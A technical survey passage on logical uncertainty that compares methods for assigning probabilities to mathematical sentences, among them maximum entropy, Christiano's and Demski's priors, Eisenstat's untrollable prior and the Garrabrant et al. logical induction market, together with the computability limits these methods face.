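*Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) discusses two existing answers to Savage. One is to relax the closure conditions on the set of events, so that a person may have probabilities for A and for B without having one for "A and B". The other uses the "Statistician's Stooge", the statistician I. J. Good's imaginary assistant, who withholds some information. For example, the assistant could pick a random position within some range of pi's digits and say only that the bet is about the digit there. If the digits in that range are evenly spread, 1/10 is a coherent probability for each possible digit. But someone who already knows the position has to ignore it, which violates the principle that we should use all our evidence.

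They propose, as they also do in a 2012 paper, keeping the rules of coherence and measuring how far a person departs from them. The *rate of incoherence* is the loss that an opponent can guarantee, divided by the amount at stake. In the example of A and B, the bookmaker is certain to lose 0.25. The two sides together put up 1 for each of the two tickets, so the rate for this pair of bets is 0.25/2, or 1/8. Other ways of measuring the amount at stake give different rates.

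Worse probabilities can have a lower rate. Suppose the distant digit of pi is a 7 and a bookmaker prices each of the ten tickets at 0.1. An opponent who has computed the digit can buy the winning ticket for 0.1 and collect 1, so the rate is 0.9. If the bookmaker uses Fox's probabilities, which are all about 1/2, nobody can win more than half of the amount at stake, so the rate is only 0.5. Yet 0.1 is the better price, because an opponent can profit for certain from Fox's prices just by knowing that exactly one digit is correct, whereas profiting for certain from a price of 0.1 requires computing the digit or at least ruling some digits out.

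How much work the opponent has to do therefore matters. In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) models arbitrage in which traders have limited computing resources. He also models fair bets on unproved statements by combining probability with the theory of algorithms. He connects this model to the mathematician Doron Zeilberger's idea of "semi-rigorous" proofs, which would establish a result with less than complete certainty, and comments that such proofs would be inherently subjective.

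### The maximum-entropy method

None of these rules picks out a single set of probabilities. Manfred, who argued against Fox's top-down approach, proposed a method that does:

1. Choose a finite set of sentences.
2. Use the available time to prove facts about these sentences and their combinations.
3. Consider the probability assignments that give every proved fact probability 1 and every sentence of the form "a and not a" probability 0. Choose the one with the highest entropy.

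Entropy measures how evenly an assignment spreads probability over the combinations of true and false. If ψ stands for a combination, the entropy in bits is minus the sum, over all the combinations, of

P(ψ) · log2 P(ψ).

With two sentences a and b and no proofs, each of the four combinations gets 1/4, and a and b both get 1/2. Now suppose we prove that a implies b and nothing else. This rules out "a and not b". The entropy is highest when the other three combinations get 1/3 each:

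| a | b | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | 1/3 |
| true | false | 0 |
| false | true | 1/3 |
| false | false | 1/3 |

Of the three remaining combinations, a is true in one and b is true in two, so P(a) = 1/3 and P(b) = 2/3. Keeping both probabilities at 1/2 would require a and b to always have the same truth value. That assignment has an entropy of 1 bit, compared with log2(3) ≈ 1.58 bits when the three combinations are equally likely, and it assumes that b implies a, which we haven't proved.

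The method can also give the expected answer for the distant digit of pi. Ten sentences, one for each possible digit, have 1,024 combinations of truth values, so each sentence starts with probability 1/2. Once the reasoner proves that no two of them can be true together, 11 combinations remain and each sentence's probability drops to 1/11. Once it also proves that one of them must be true, ten combinations remain and each probability becomes 1/10.

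However, the result depends on which sentences we choose. If the set contains only "the digit is a 7", that sentence gets 1/2. If it contains a sentence for each of the nine possible first digits of a Benford number such as 3↑↑↑3, each gets 1/9, although the sensible probability of a 1 is about 0.301. Someone who had proved that 301 of a thousand sentences saying "the first digit is a 1" were true, without knowing which, would correctly give each a probability of 0.301 by symmetry. But the method can't use the frequency among numbers we have computed to assign probabilities for numbers we haven't.

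The calculation is still hard when we start from a limited reasoner. Fifty sentences have about 10^15 combinations of truth values. Even deciding whether a list of proved facts leaves any combination possible is a version of the satisfiability problem, which nobody knows how to solve quickly in general.

### Christiano's method

Paul Christiano's *Non-Omniscience, Probabilistic Inference, and Metamathematics* tries to make the calculation manageable. The abstract, in MIRI's *New report* (2014), describes a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to sentences and updates them on observations. It identifies the main difficulty as relaxing logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner while still allowing useful inferences. Manfred gives a simplified version of the method:

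1. Choose a finite set of sentences, including the negation of each one.
2. Apply a weakened test of consistency, which a computer can carry out on pairs of sentences in polynomial time. For example, a sentence and its double negation must have the same probability.
3. Give each sentence a starting weight based on its description length, with shorter sentences getting more.
4. Among the probabilities that pass the test, choose those closest to the starting weights, as measured by cross-entropy.

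A sentence and its negation must have probabilities that add up to 1, and with no other information each gets 1/2, so the weights don't make every long sentence improbable. Length starts to matter when there are several competing options.

A weaker test misses some mistakes. Suppose the three sentences saying that a group has one element, two elements, or more than two each have probability 1/2, as in Fox's formula. No two of them can be true together, so their probabilities should add up to at most 1, but they add up to 3/2. A test that only checks the sums of pairs doesn't detect this, because each pair adds up to exactly 1.

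Manfred notes that there is a range of tests between checking pairs and checking every combination, and refers to Christiano's discussion of positive semidefinite methods, which use the fact that the average of a squared quantity can't be negative. For the three sentences, one such quantity is the number that are true, minus 1. Since no two can be true together, the average of its square would be 1 minus the sum of their probabilities, which is 1 − 3/2 = −1/2. A negative average is impossible, so the test detects the mistake. A computer can check the averages for all quantities of this type together, without going through every combination.

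### How similar the two approaches become

Manfred classifies Christiano's method as top-down and his own as bottom-up, but claims they are very similar. Both take a finite set of sentences, prove the same sorts of facts about them, and choose the probabilities that stay closest to a starting point. His method starts from an even spread over the combinations, and Christiano's starts from the weighting by length.

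He then adds a version of the Demski prior for limited resources, which draws from a finite set of sentences and stops when it has accepted or rejected them all. We can test the comparison with the three sentences about groups, again with weights in the ratio 4:2:1. Suppose we have proved that exactly one of them is true. Cross-entropy can run in either direction, so take the version that minimises the sum of −w · log P, where w is the weight of a sentence and P its probability. Without the negations, Christiano's method gives the same 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 as Demski's. If we include the negations, each with the same weight as the sentence it negates, the results are:

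| Method | One element | Two elements | More than two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Christiano's, simplified | 0.415 | 0.342 | 0.243 |
| Demski's, with limited resources | 0.393 | 0.321 | 0.286 |

The two methods that use length are different, but they produce the same order and fairly similar probabilities. Maximum entropy gives a different answer because it has no weights.

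The methods can also give different probabilities after the same proof. If the set contains only a, b and their negations, all with the same weight, Christiano's method starts with a and b at 1/2 each. Proving that a implies b requires P(a) ≤ P(b), which already holds, so nothing changes. Maximum entropy moves a to 1/3 and b to 2/3. To get a similar shift from Christiano's method, we would have to add combinations such as "a and b" to the set.

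Manfred's warning about how he picked his examples applies to Christiano's report. He noticed that the report resembled his own proposal, and a week later wrote a general discussion that concluded with the resemblance. He added Demski's prior as another case, but he adapted it to limited resources himself. When a reader summarised his view as a starting distribution modified by repeated consistency checks, Manfred called this a bit misleading, since one could also create all the probabilities at once or by random sampling.

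A comparison that Manfred did not make supports his approach. Hutter and colleagues extend a few given probabilities to other sentences by staying as close as possible to a prior. If that prior gives equal weight to every combination of truth values and we are certain only that a implies b, their method also gives a probability of 1/3 to a and 2/3 to b. But they exclude every combination that has no model, while Manfred excludes only those he has refuted. With enough time, both exclude the same combinations, at least when we don't require the Gaifman condition.

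However, the algorithm that passes the generalised Benford test is bottom-up but doesn't fit the pattern. It copies frequencies from a reference class without checking whether its probabilities are consistent. Manfred's claim is therefore plausible for methods that work by excluding contradictions, but not true of bottom-up methods in general.

### Whether short sentences should get more weight

The largest difference between Christiano's method and Manfred's is the weighting by length. Manfred has doubts about what could justify this weighting, but he thinks it is essential for guarantees about learning from examples.

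A general law shows what we lose without it. Let G be a law such as Goldbach's conjecture, and suppose that the set contains G and n of its cases that we haven't checked. We have proved that G implies each case. If G is true, all the cases are true, which is one combination. If G is false, the listed cases can be true or false in any pattern (the exception may be a number outside the set), which gives 2^n combinations. Maximum entropy therefore gives

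P(G) = 1/(2^n + 1).

With ten unchecked cases, the probability of G is 1/1025. It is the same whether we have checked no cases or a million, because a proved case is true in every remaining combination. It rises only if we run out of unchecked cases, and we can always lower it again by listing more.

Suppose that G is ten bits long and has prior probability 2^(−10), or 1/1024, and that if G is false we treat each case as a fair coin toss. Each case that holds then doubles the odds on G. After ten such cases its probability is about 1/2, and after twenty it is about 0.999, however many cases remain unchecked. The limited reasoner can learn from the cases in this way because it doesn't know the result of each check in advance, whereas a reasoner with a coherent prior that is certain of PA can't.

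But the weighting has a drawback. If exactly nine of ten numbers have some property Q, and c is an arbitrary one of the ten, maximum entropy gives Q(c) a probability of 0.9, since nothing distinguishes c from the others. If Q(c) is seven bits shorter than the corresponding sentences about the other nine numbers, it gets 128 times as much weight. The version of Christiano's method used for the table then gives Q(c) a probability of only about 0.52, and the probability for each of the other numbers rises to about 0.94 so that the ten probabilities still add up to nine. Christiano found the same mistake in the Demski prior.

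There is no general reason to think that long sentences tend to be false. Extending A to "A and B and C" can't make it more probable, but extending it to "A or B or C" can't make it less probable. Giving shorter sentences more weight makes more sense for laws that compete to explain the same cases. If infinitely many laws are mutually incompatible, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so only finitely many can be above any given positive level. If there are also only finitely many laws of each length, their probabilities must approach zero as the laws get longer.

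Any fixed set of positive weights with a finite total would let us learn a law from its cases, given enough of them. Length is just a convenient way to choose the weights, so this argument doesn't show that short laws are more often true. As with Solomonoff's prior, the guarantee comes from never giving a law too little weight. This is a reason to use weights of this kind for general laws, but not to let the length of a number's description affect the probability that it has Q.

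## What computable priors must give up

The limited reasoners of Gaifman, Manfred and Christiano take account of only some proofs, and no program could take account of them all. If a program could compute a coherent prior for PA to any desired accuracy, we could compute each sentence's probability to within 1/4 and sort the sentences by whether the result is above 1/2. This would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no program can do.

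A computation can still converge to a coherent prior. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, use a standard construction from logic that builds a list by going through all the sentences in order. It adds each sentence to the axioms unless the axioms and the sentences already added refute it, in which case it adds the negation. We can never be sure that a refutation won't turn up later, but if we assume there is none until we find one, each entry on the list changes only finitely often. A single list gives every sentence probability 1 or 0, so evidence can't change its probabilities, but it can change those of an average of several lists that start from different facts about the world.

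Mercier and colleagues also prove that no computation can approach a coherent prior for PA from one side only, as it can with M. If our estimates of P(A) and P(not A) both rose towards the true values, then 1 minus the estimate of P(not A) would fall towards P(A) from above. We could wait until the two bounds on P(A) were as close as we liked, so P would be computable. Without such bounds, Mercier and colleagues think approximability is worth very little. For "finite beings like us", they write, "a miss here is as good as a mile". Statisticians also rely on results about the long run, but they usually know how fast their estimates converge.

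### Certainty about Π1 sentences

An approximable prior can therefore be coherent, but not while satisfying the Gaifman condition for the whole numbers. Demski (2013) mentions this in *Unifying Probability and Logic for Learning*, a mailing list discussion, and describes looking for something similar that might be possible. The obvious candidate is to apply the condition only to checkable properties. PA proves every true case of such a property, so this amounts to giving probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence.

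This property would be useful because a reasoner who had it would become certain that PA is consistent, as is any other consistent set of axioms that a program can list. The reasoner would also learn a good deal about its own future probabilities. For example, "from stage 1,000 on, I never give Goldbach's conjecture a probability below 0.9" is a Π1 sentence if a program computes the probabilities.

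Will Sawin showed at a workshop in July 2013 that a reasoner whose confidence in every true Π1 sentence tends to 1 must give some true Π2 sentences low probabilities. According to MIRI's summary of Sawin and Demski's report, if the reasoner also has "some plausible coherence properties", its limiting probabilities for some short, true Π2 sentences must be arbitrarily low.

Two coherence properties are enough for a proof. Write P_n(A) for the probability of A at stage n. The premises are:

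- A program computes P_n(A) for every stage n and every sentence A.
- If A is a true Π1 sentence, P_n(A) tends to 1.
- If P_n(A) tends to 1 and PA proves that A implies B, then P_n(B) tends to 1.
- P_n(A) + P_n(not A) tends to 1.

Gödel's methods let us write a sentence H that refers to its own probability:

H = "there is a stage N after which P_n(H) is never above 0.99".

The proof has four steps.

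1. Suppose that H is true and that N is such a stage. Then "for every n after N, P_n(H) is at most 0.99" is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability tends to 1.
2. This Π1 sentence implies H, so P_n(H) also tends to 1. But then P_n(H) must rise above 0.99 at some stage after N, which is a contradiction. So H is false.
3. Since H is false, P_n(H) rises above 0.99 infinitely often.
4. "Not H" is therefore true, and it is a Π2 sentence: for every N there is a later stage n at which P_n(H) is above 0.99. At those stages, the probability of "not H" is about 0.01 or less.

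If the probability of "not H" has a limit, the limit is at most 0.01. Replacing 0.99 with 0.999 gives another true sentence, and the limit of its probability, if any, is at most 0.001. Adding more nines lowers the bound further. The reasoner's record of its past probabilities doesn't help, because each stage n where P_n(H) rises above 0.99 confirms what "not H" claims for every N before n, yet the reasoner still returns to near-certainty that H is true.

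These premises become contradictory if we also require the probability of every sentence to have a limit. Let R be the sentence "from some stage on, P_n(R) stays at or below 2/3, and from no earlier stage on does it stay at or above 1/3". If P_n(R) has a limit, it must eventually stay at or below 2/3 or stay at or above 1/3. Suppose it starts to stay at or below 2/3 no later than it starts to stay at or above 1/3. Then R is true. PA can rule out the earlier stages by calculation, so it can derive R from a true Π1 sentence. P_n(R) therefore tends to 1, which is impossible because it stays at or below 2/3. Otherwise, PA can derive "not R" in the same way, so P_n(R) tends to 0, which is impossible because it stays at or above 1/3.

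It follows that no approximable coherent prior for PA gives probability 1 to every true Π1 sentence. A coherent prior that a computation can converge to therefore cannot satisfy even the part of the Gaifman condition that covers simple laws like Goldbach's conjecture.

Dropping the requirement that P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 solves only part of the problem. It seems a good premise to drop, since bets on undecidable sentences may never pay off and so don't force us to accept it. Without it, the reasoner need not disbelieve the true sentence "not H". But the first three steps of the proof don't use this premise, so the reasoner still becomes almost certain of the false sentence H again and again.

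Dropping the premise about implication makes a computable prior possible. A program can assume that every Π1 sentence is true until it finds a counterexample, and give probability 1/2 to all sentences that are neither Π1 nor the negation of one. But someone using these probabilities could be certain that a particular number has a property and still give only 1/2 to the claim that some number has it.

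The least harmful option is to give up certainty about some true Π1 sentences. The Demski prior does this, because it always assigns some probability to a counterexample to a law that PA doesn't prove. This seems tolerable, since someone who is 99.9% sure that PA is consistent can do nearly everything that someone certain of it can. Demski reported that the workshop participants had come to think the Gaifman condition was "probably a bad idea".

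### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

Since a program can't compute a coherent prior for PA, we might require only that its probabilities respect truth tables, and have it learn the rest of mathematics by updating on theorems as they arrive. Demski shows in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* that someone who chooses which theorems to present to such a reasoner can push its probabilities up and down without saying anything false.

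The maximum-entropy method shows how this works. As with a general law and its unchecked cases, proving that a implies each of n otherwise independent sentences reduces its probability to

P(a) = 1/(1 + 2^n).

After ten implications, P(a) has fallen from 1/2 to 1/1025. To raise it again, we prove that "not a" implies each of m further sentences. There are then 2^m equally likely combinations in which a is true and 2^n in which it is false, so

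P(a) = 2^m/(2^m + 2^n),

which is 1024/1025 when n is 10 and m is 20.

Suitable sentences are easy to find because every statement implies every theorem. Suppose we have computed a distant digit of pi and found that it is even. "If Goldbach's conjecture is true, this digit is even" is then a theorem, although the digit has nothing to do with the conjecture. A reasoner who gives the digit a 1/2 chance of being even will halve the odds on Goldbach's conjecture after learning this theorem. If we know that another digit is odd, we can double the odds with "if Goldbach's conjecture is false, that digit is odd". Revealing the digits would undo both changes, but we can always present theorems about new digits first.

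Lowering the probability of an assumption is legitimate when it turns out to have an implausible consequence. Demski gives the example of the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which the axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning this may reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. The problem arises when someone selects the consequences.

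Demski's theorem covers every reasoner that meets four conditions:

- A program can compute its prior P to within any margin of error.
- P obeys the addition rule and gives probability 1 to every sentence that is true by truth tables alone.
- P gives no theorem of PA probability 0.
- On learning a theorem, the reasoner conditions on it by Bayes' rule.

For any sentence A with a probability strictly between 0 and 1, some sequence of theorems then brings P(A) as close to 0 as we like, and another brings it as close to 1 as we like. Demski credits the proof of this version mainly to Garrabrant.

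The proof uses a theorem B for which P(B given A) is at most 0.51. Such a theorem must exist. If P(B given A) were above 0.51 for every theorem B, it would be below 0.49 for every refutable sentence B, and a program could separate theorems from refutable sentences by computing it closely enough. No program can separate them. We can find a suitable B, or one only slightly above 0.51, by trying theorems in turn. Since B is a theorem, "A implies B" is one too. Conditioning on it removes the possibility "A and not B" and leaves "not A" as it was, so it multiplies the odds on A by P(B given A), which reduces them by about half or more.

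The new probabilities still meet all the conditions, so we can repeat the procedure. Ten repetitions reduce the odds of A by a factor of more than 800. To increase P(A), we apply the procedure to "not A" instead. This does not work on a coherent prior for PA because it already gives every theorem probability 1, but no program can compute such a prior.

Demski had hoped to use a reasoner that conditions on "A is provable" instead of on A itself, and is certain that every provable sentence is true. We can also mislead this reasoner, under slightly different conditions. We can push P(A) towards 0 if the reasoner gives some probability to A being refutable, and towards 1 if it gives some probability to A being provable. For some undecidable sentences, both conditions hold forever, so we can keep their probabilities swinging between values near 0 and near 1 by adding extra theorems to any given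 sequence of proofs. The probability of a sentence that has a proof or refutation can also swing in this way until the proof or refutation appears, so the reasoner may become almost certain of something that later turns out to be false.

Demski worried more about reasoners who mislead themselves by looking for proofs in an unlucky order than about dishonest colleagues. It would help if probabilities settled whenever the person choosing the proofs had less computing power than the reasoner, but Demski thought this unlikely. A commenter suggested that the swings in probability might stay within limits if a proof of "A implies B" were always followed by a proof of "not A implies B".

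Someone at MIRI suggested a more general approach: taking account of where the information comes from. If a person shows us only red balls from a pit, what we should conclude about the other balls depends on how that person chose which ones to show. Similarly, a reasoner that expected to see mostly evidence against A would have less reason to change its mind when that evidence arrived. Demski did not yet know how to model this.

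### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a simple way to include the source. His prior, described in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, starts with a fixed distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive probability of being drawn. It then works like the Demski prior, except that it checks for contradictions only with truth tables.

Eisenstat's new idea is to treat the random sequence of sentences as the list of theorems the reasoner will see. If the first theorem is T, the reasoner conditions on "the first sentence drawn is T", whereas Demski's reasoner conditions only on T being true.

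Suppose that the reasoner learns "A implies B", and that the sentences A, "not A", B and "not B" are equally likely to be drawn next. (We ignore all other sentences.) If the next one is A, then A is true. If it is "not A" or "not B", then A is false. If it is B, then A and "not A" are still equally likely. The probability of A is therefore

1/4 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 3/8,

compared with 1/3 under the maximum-entropy method. The difference grows quickly. If A implies ten such sentences, the same calculation gives A a probability of about 0.09 instead of 1/1025.

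In general, as long as truth tables don't rule out A, the next sentence drawn may be A, so the probability of A is at least μ(A). By the same argument, it is at most 1 − μ(not A) as long as truth tables don't rule out "not A". If μ gives 0.01 to both A and "not A", the probability of A stays between 0.01 and 0.99 whatever theorems we show the reasoner, unless A or "not A" follows from them by truth tables.

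A program can compute this prior as accurately as desired. At every step, at least one of A and "not A" is consistent with the sentences drawn so far, so the chance that the step settles A is at least 0.01 in this example. After 1,000 steps, the chance that A is still unsettled is below 0.0001. Checking truth tables takes finite, though possibly exponential, time.

Updating keeps the probabilities computable here because any consistent list of theorems has a positive probability of coming first, so each new probability is a ratio of two computable numbers with a positive denominator. In general, a computable joint distribution can have conditional distributions that no program computes, as Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) show in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*.

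The probabilities also converge, even for sentences that nobody ever proves or refutes. For any undecidable sentence A, there is a finite set of other undecidable sentences large enough that the process will almost certainly draw A or "not A" before any undecidable sentence outside the set. There are only finitely many logical relations within the set, so the reasoner eventually finds all the ones it will ever find. After that, new theorems connecting A with sentences outside the set barely change A's probability.

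The limiting probabilities depend only on which theorems the reasoner eventually sees, not on their order. If it eventually sees every theorem of PA, its probabilities converge to a coherent assignment for PA.

Eisenstat's prior therefore keeps Bayes' rule, computability and coherence with truth tables. It already meets the minimum requirement that Mercier and colleagues suggest for a computable prior that learns logic: someone who has learned A and "A implies B" should be certain of B.

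### What Eisenstat's prior gives up

The reasoner has to assume, falsely, that theorems are random draws from μ and that it will eventually learn the truth value of every sentence, including the undecidable ones. As a comment on *an untrollable mathematician illustrated* points out, it also never infers that someone is choosing what it sees. Even after a long run of theorems that count against A, it expects the next sentence to come from the same distribution. The fixed distribution limits manipulation without modeling the manipulator, which the suggestion at MIRI would have required.

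The limits also protect few sentences. The probabilities in μ add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have probability 0.01 or more. Another commenter notes that, whatever range of swings we consider harmful, the guarantee rules it out for only finitely many sentences. This seems arbitrary for a series of similar statements, such as the cases in a proof by induction, because μ protects the early cases much better than the later ones. The swings eventually die down, but the convergence result doesn't establish when.

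The limit on P(A) also prevents the reasoner from becoming certain of some true general laws. If PA is consistent, it can't prove the Π1 sentence that states its consistency, so the probability of that sentence never goes above 1 minus the weight of its negation. The same applies to Goldbach's conjecture if PA can't prove it, no matter how many even numbers we check. Any prior with an approximable coherent limit must fall short of certainty for some true Π1 sentences, and here the rule that prevents manipulation makes the gap at least the weight of the sentence's negation.

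Finally, truth tables ignore what "all" and "some" mean. The reasoner treats "all even numbers above 2 are sums of two primes" and "100 is a sum of two primes" as unrelated until someone shows it that the first implies the second. It also has no known way to benefit from patterns among theorems before it sees their proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues define a standard for this, called inductive coherence. Suppose that a fast program lists groups of three sentences, and PA proves that exactly one sentence in each group is true. The probabilities given to the nth group at stage n must then add up to nearly 1 for large n, even if the proofs are far too long to find by that stage. *An Untrollable Mathematician* proves no such result about Eisenstat's prior.

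### Learning which rules theorems obey

In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, the forum writer Diffractor tried to design a prior that learns to trust a program after checking many of the theorems it prints. The modified Demski prior can give positive probability to the program's whole infinite output. Diffractor thinks a prior that we can compute to within a known margin of error cannot do this, because we can never rule out that the program will print the sentence A later.

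Diffractor therefore replaces programs that print sentences with programs that test lists of sentences. Each must accept or reject a list within a time limit. One such program might reject any list that contains both "program T prints A" and "not A", which expresses trust in T without predicting what T will print. A check for truth-table consistency is another example, and Eisenstat's prior uses only that one. The new prior draws tests at random and builds up a list of sentences as follows:

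1. Draw a test, and add it to the pool if it accepts the list so far within its time limit.
2. Draw a sentence A from a distribution in which A and "not A" are equally likely.
3. Run every test in the pool on the list with A added and on the list with "not A" added. Remove any test that runs out of time or rejects both.
4. Compare the total weight of the tests that accept only A with the total weight of those that accept only "not A". Add A or "not A" to the list with probabilities in this ratio, and remove the tests that rejected the sentence added.
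5. Go back to step 1.

If the reasoner conditions on actual theorems, any test that rejects one of them drops out of the pool, and the remaining tests should determine what the reasoner expects. Unlike Eisenstat's prior, this one also allows uncertainty about truth tables, which is realistic because checking a formula with hundreds of parts can be far beyond any computer.

Diffractor describes the case for these properties as "handwaving", and later found a problem with it. One possible test rejects a list if it contains several sentences, the statement that together they imply A, and "not A". A list can grow so that this test rejects both A and "not A", and the test then drops out. The prior therefore assigns a probability close to 1 to the claim that a rule which has held for every theorem so far will eventually fail. Diffractor proposed letting the process stop in such cases and rescaling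 the probabilities of A and "not A" to sum to 1. Diffractor says the result would still be computable, though with very loose bounds on the time required, but the post does not include the proof. It also leaves open how to combine the method with sequence prediction.

### Finite and countable additivity

Another result seems to restrict computable priors further. The usual axioms of probability require *countable additivity*, which means that the probabilities in an infinite list of mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them happens. Bruno de Finetti thought requiring this for finite lists was enough. He wanted to allow a fair lottery with one ticket for every whole number, where each ticket has probability 0 of winning but some ticket is certain to win. The probabilities in such a lottery are *merely finitely additive*.

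Lopez-Wild, in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, proves that no program can compute a merely finitely additive probability on a countably generated algebra, meaning a collection of events built from a countable list of basic ones. His proof relies on the fact that a program must start its output after reading only finitely much of its input. In the lottery, suppose that a program receives a set of tickets one fact at a time, and reads that the set contains ticket 1, ticket 2, ticket 3 and so on. At some point it must output a first estimate of the probability that the winning ticket is in the set. An estimate near 1 is wrong if the set turns out to contain no further tickets, since the correct answer is then 0, and an estimate near 0 is wrong if the set turns out to contain every ticket. Lopez-Wild concludes that a limited reasoner's beliefs must be countably additive if they are coherent.

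The result depends on how the program receives the events. Suppose the only events are finite sets of tickets and sets that leave out finitely many tickets, and each set is fully described by a finite list and a label saying which kind it is. A program can then compute the lottery's probabilities by reading the label, since the finite sets have probability 0 and the others have probability 1. Lopez-Wild's theorem excludes this because he presents sets differently, using the usual topology for ordered collections. Sentences are also finite descriptions, so his argument doesn't directly apply to them.

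Requiring countable additivity also excludes no coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences. By compactness, every such assignment extends to a countably additive measure on models, as Mercier, Lopez-Wild and colleagues prove for PA and its extensions. De Finetti's lottery can be expressed in such a language by adding a symbol for "ticket x wins". The sentences "ticket 1 wins", "ticket 2 wins" and so on each get probability 0, while "some ticket wins" gets probability 1. The corresponding measure puts all its weight on models in which the winning ticket has a non-standard number, so the zeros do not violate countable additivity.

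If we allow only models that contain just the ordinary whole numbers, the lottery's probabilities become only finitely additive and violate the Gaifman condition. The lottery is therefore a counterexample to Mercier and colleagues' claim that restricting the models this way guarantees the condition. To construct it, we can give each sentence the value it approaches in a suitable limit of models where ticket 1 wins, ticket 2 wins, and so on. The resulting probabilities obey the addition rule and give probability 1 to everything true in all the allowed models. The Gaifman condition follows only if we also assume countable additivity. Mercier and colleagues' proof that the condition rules out every prior definable in arithmetic does not depend on their claim about restricting the models.

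### What only an uncomputable prior can have

For priors over the sentences of arithmetic, these results give the following picture:

| Property | Possible for a computable prior? | Possible for an approximable prior? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence with truth tables | Yes | Yes |
| Bayesian updates that converge for any order of proofs | Yes, if the reasoner also conditions on each theorem's place in the sequence | Yes |
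| Coherence over PA | No | Yes |
| Coherence over PA, with probability 1 for every true Π1 sentence | No | No |
| Coherence over PA, with the Gaifman condition for the whole numbers | No | No |

Only an uncomputable prior can be coherent over PA, but a reasoner with computable probabilities can approach such a prior, as Eisenstat's reasoner does when it sees every theorem. No computation converges to a coherent prior that has either of the last two properties, so a reasoner whose computable probabilities converge to a coherent prior will always be unsure of some true Π1 sentences.

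## Logical induction

Nobody has shown that Eisenstat's prior learns patterns among theorems before the theorems are proved. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their algorithm, which doesn't rely on Bayes' rule, does learn such patterns. They call it "a Solomonoff-style approach" because, like Solomonoff's prior, it combines the contributions of a huge collection of programs. These programs look for mistakes in the combined probabilities and bet against them, but they need not make predictions of their own.

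### The market

Logical induction associates each sentence with a share worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. Every day, the reasoner announces a price between 0 and 1 for each share and agrees to buy or sell any number of shares at that price. These prices are the reasoner's probabilities. Meanwhile, a slow *deductive process* lists theorems. By day n, for example, it might have listed every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

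A *trader* is a program that outputs a strategy for each day. The strategy sets how many shares of various sentences to buy or sell, as a continuous function of that day's prices and all earlier ones. The program must produce its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

To define when a trader beats the market, we must value shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. A world is *plausible* on day n if it assigns true or false to every sentence, obeys truth tables, and agrees with all the theorems listed by that day. In each plausible world, a trader's worth is its cash plus the value of the shares it owns, minus the value of those it has sold without owning. The trader *exploits* the market if its worth, taken over all days and all plausible worlds, is bounded below but not above. The *logical induction criterion* requires that no trader exploits the market. A *logical inductor*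 is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion.

Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" is always 0.50 and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most 5. From then on, every share is worth 1 in all plausible worlds, so the trader gains 0.50 a day forever and exploits the market.

Valuing shares by plausible worlds also gives meaning to bets on undecidable sentences, which never pay out. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 0.20 and 10 shares of B at 0.30, for a total of 5. Once the process has listed "A or B", at least one is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10. If the prices never changed, the trader could repeat this without limit. The criterion therefore restricts the probabilities of undecidable sentences too.

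### Exploiting a mispriced implication

Suppose the deductive process has listed "A implies B", but A costs 0.70 and B costs 0.60. A coherent reasoner would never give A a higher probability than B. A trader can sell one share of A and buy one share of B, which leaves 0.10 in cash. B is true in every plausible world where A is true, so the share of B covers whatever the trader owes on A. The trader gains at least 0.10 each day without knowing whether A or B is true.

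The rule "trade one share whenever A costs more than B" would break the continuity requirement, because the number of shares would jump from 0 to 1 as the price of A passed the price of B. The trader can instead trade a number of shares equal to the price difference. At a difference of 0.10, it trades a tenth of a share and gains 0.01 a day, so its total gain still grows without limit.

The same idea works before anyone has proved the implication. Suppose that a fast program lists pairs of sentences A_n and B_n, and that PA proves each "A_n implies B_n", but only long after day n. When A_n costs at least 0.10 more than B_n on day n, the trader sells a share of A_n and buys one of B_n. Until the proof arrives, it could lose up to 0.90, because there are still plausible worlds where A_n is true and B_n is false. It therefore waits for the proof before it trades again. Each completed trade adds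 at least 0.10 to its worth, so if the prices made this mistake infinitely often, the trader would exploit the market while never risking more than 1. A logical inductor can therefore make the mistake only finitely many times. After that, A_n always costs less than 0.10 more than B_n on day n, even though the implication has not yet been proved.

### The algorithm

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor by merging all the traders into one and finding prices at which the merged trader can gain almost nothing. The algorithm has four parts:

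1. *List the traders.* Pair every program with every polynomial. On day n, run the program for the number of steps that the polynomial allows, and make no trade if it fails to output a valid strategy. Every polynomial-time trader appears somewhere on this list. Trader k starts on day k, so only finitely many are active at a time.
2. *Cap their budgets.* For each trader, make copies with budgets b = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Scale down each copy's trades so that it can't lose more than b in any plausible world.
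3. *Weight and combine them.* Multiply the trades of the copy of trader k with budget b by 2^(−k−b), and add up all the copies.
4. *Set the prices.* Find prices for day n at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) that day in any world.

For example, if a copy with a budget of 1 is worth −0.60 in some plausible world, the cap lets it lose only 0.40 more there. If today's trade could lose 0.80 in that world, the algorithm halves the trade. There are infinitely many budgets, but on any given day all sufficiently large ones leave the trades unchanged, so a program can still calculate the sum.

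The prices have to suit the trades, which themselves depend on the prices. To find suitable prices, any list of prices can be adjusted by raising each price by the number of shares that the combined trader would buy at those prices, or lowering it by the number it would sell, and cutting off the results at 0 and 1. Because the strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves at least one list of prices unchanged. At those prices, the combined trader buys only sentences that already cost 1 and sells only sentences that cost 0, so it can't gain in any world. The exact prices may not be fractions, so the algorithm tries lists of fractions until it finds one that comes close enough.

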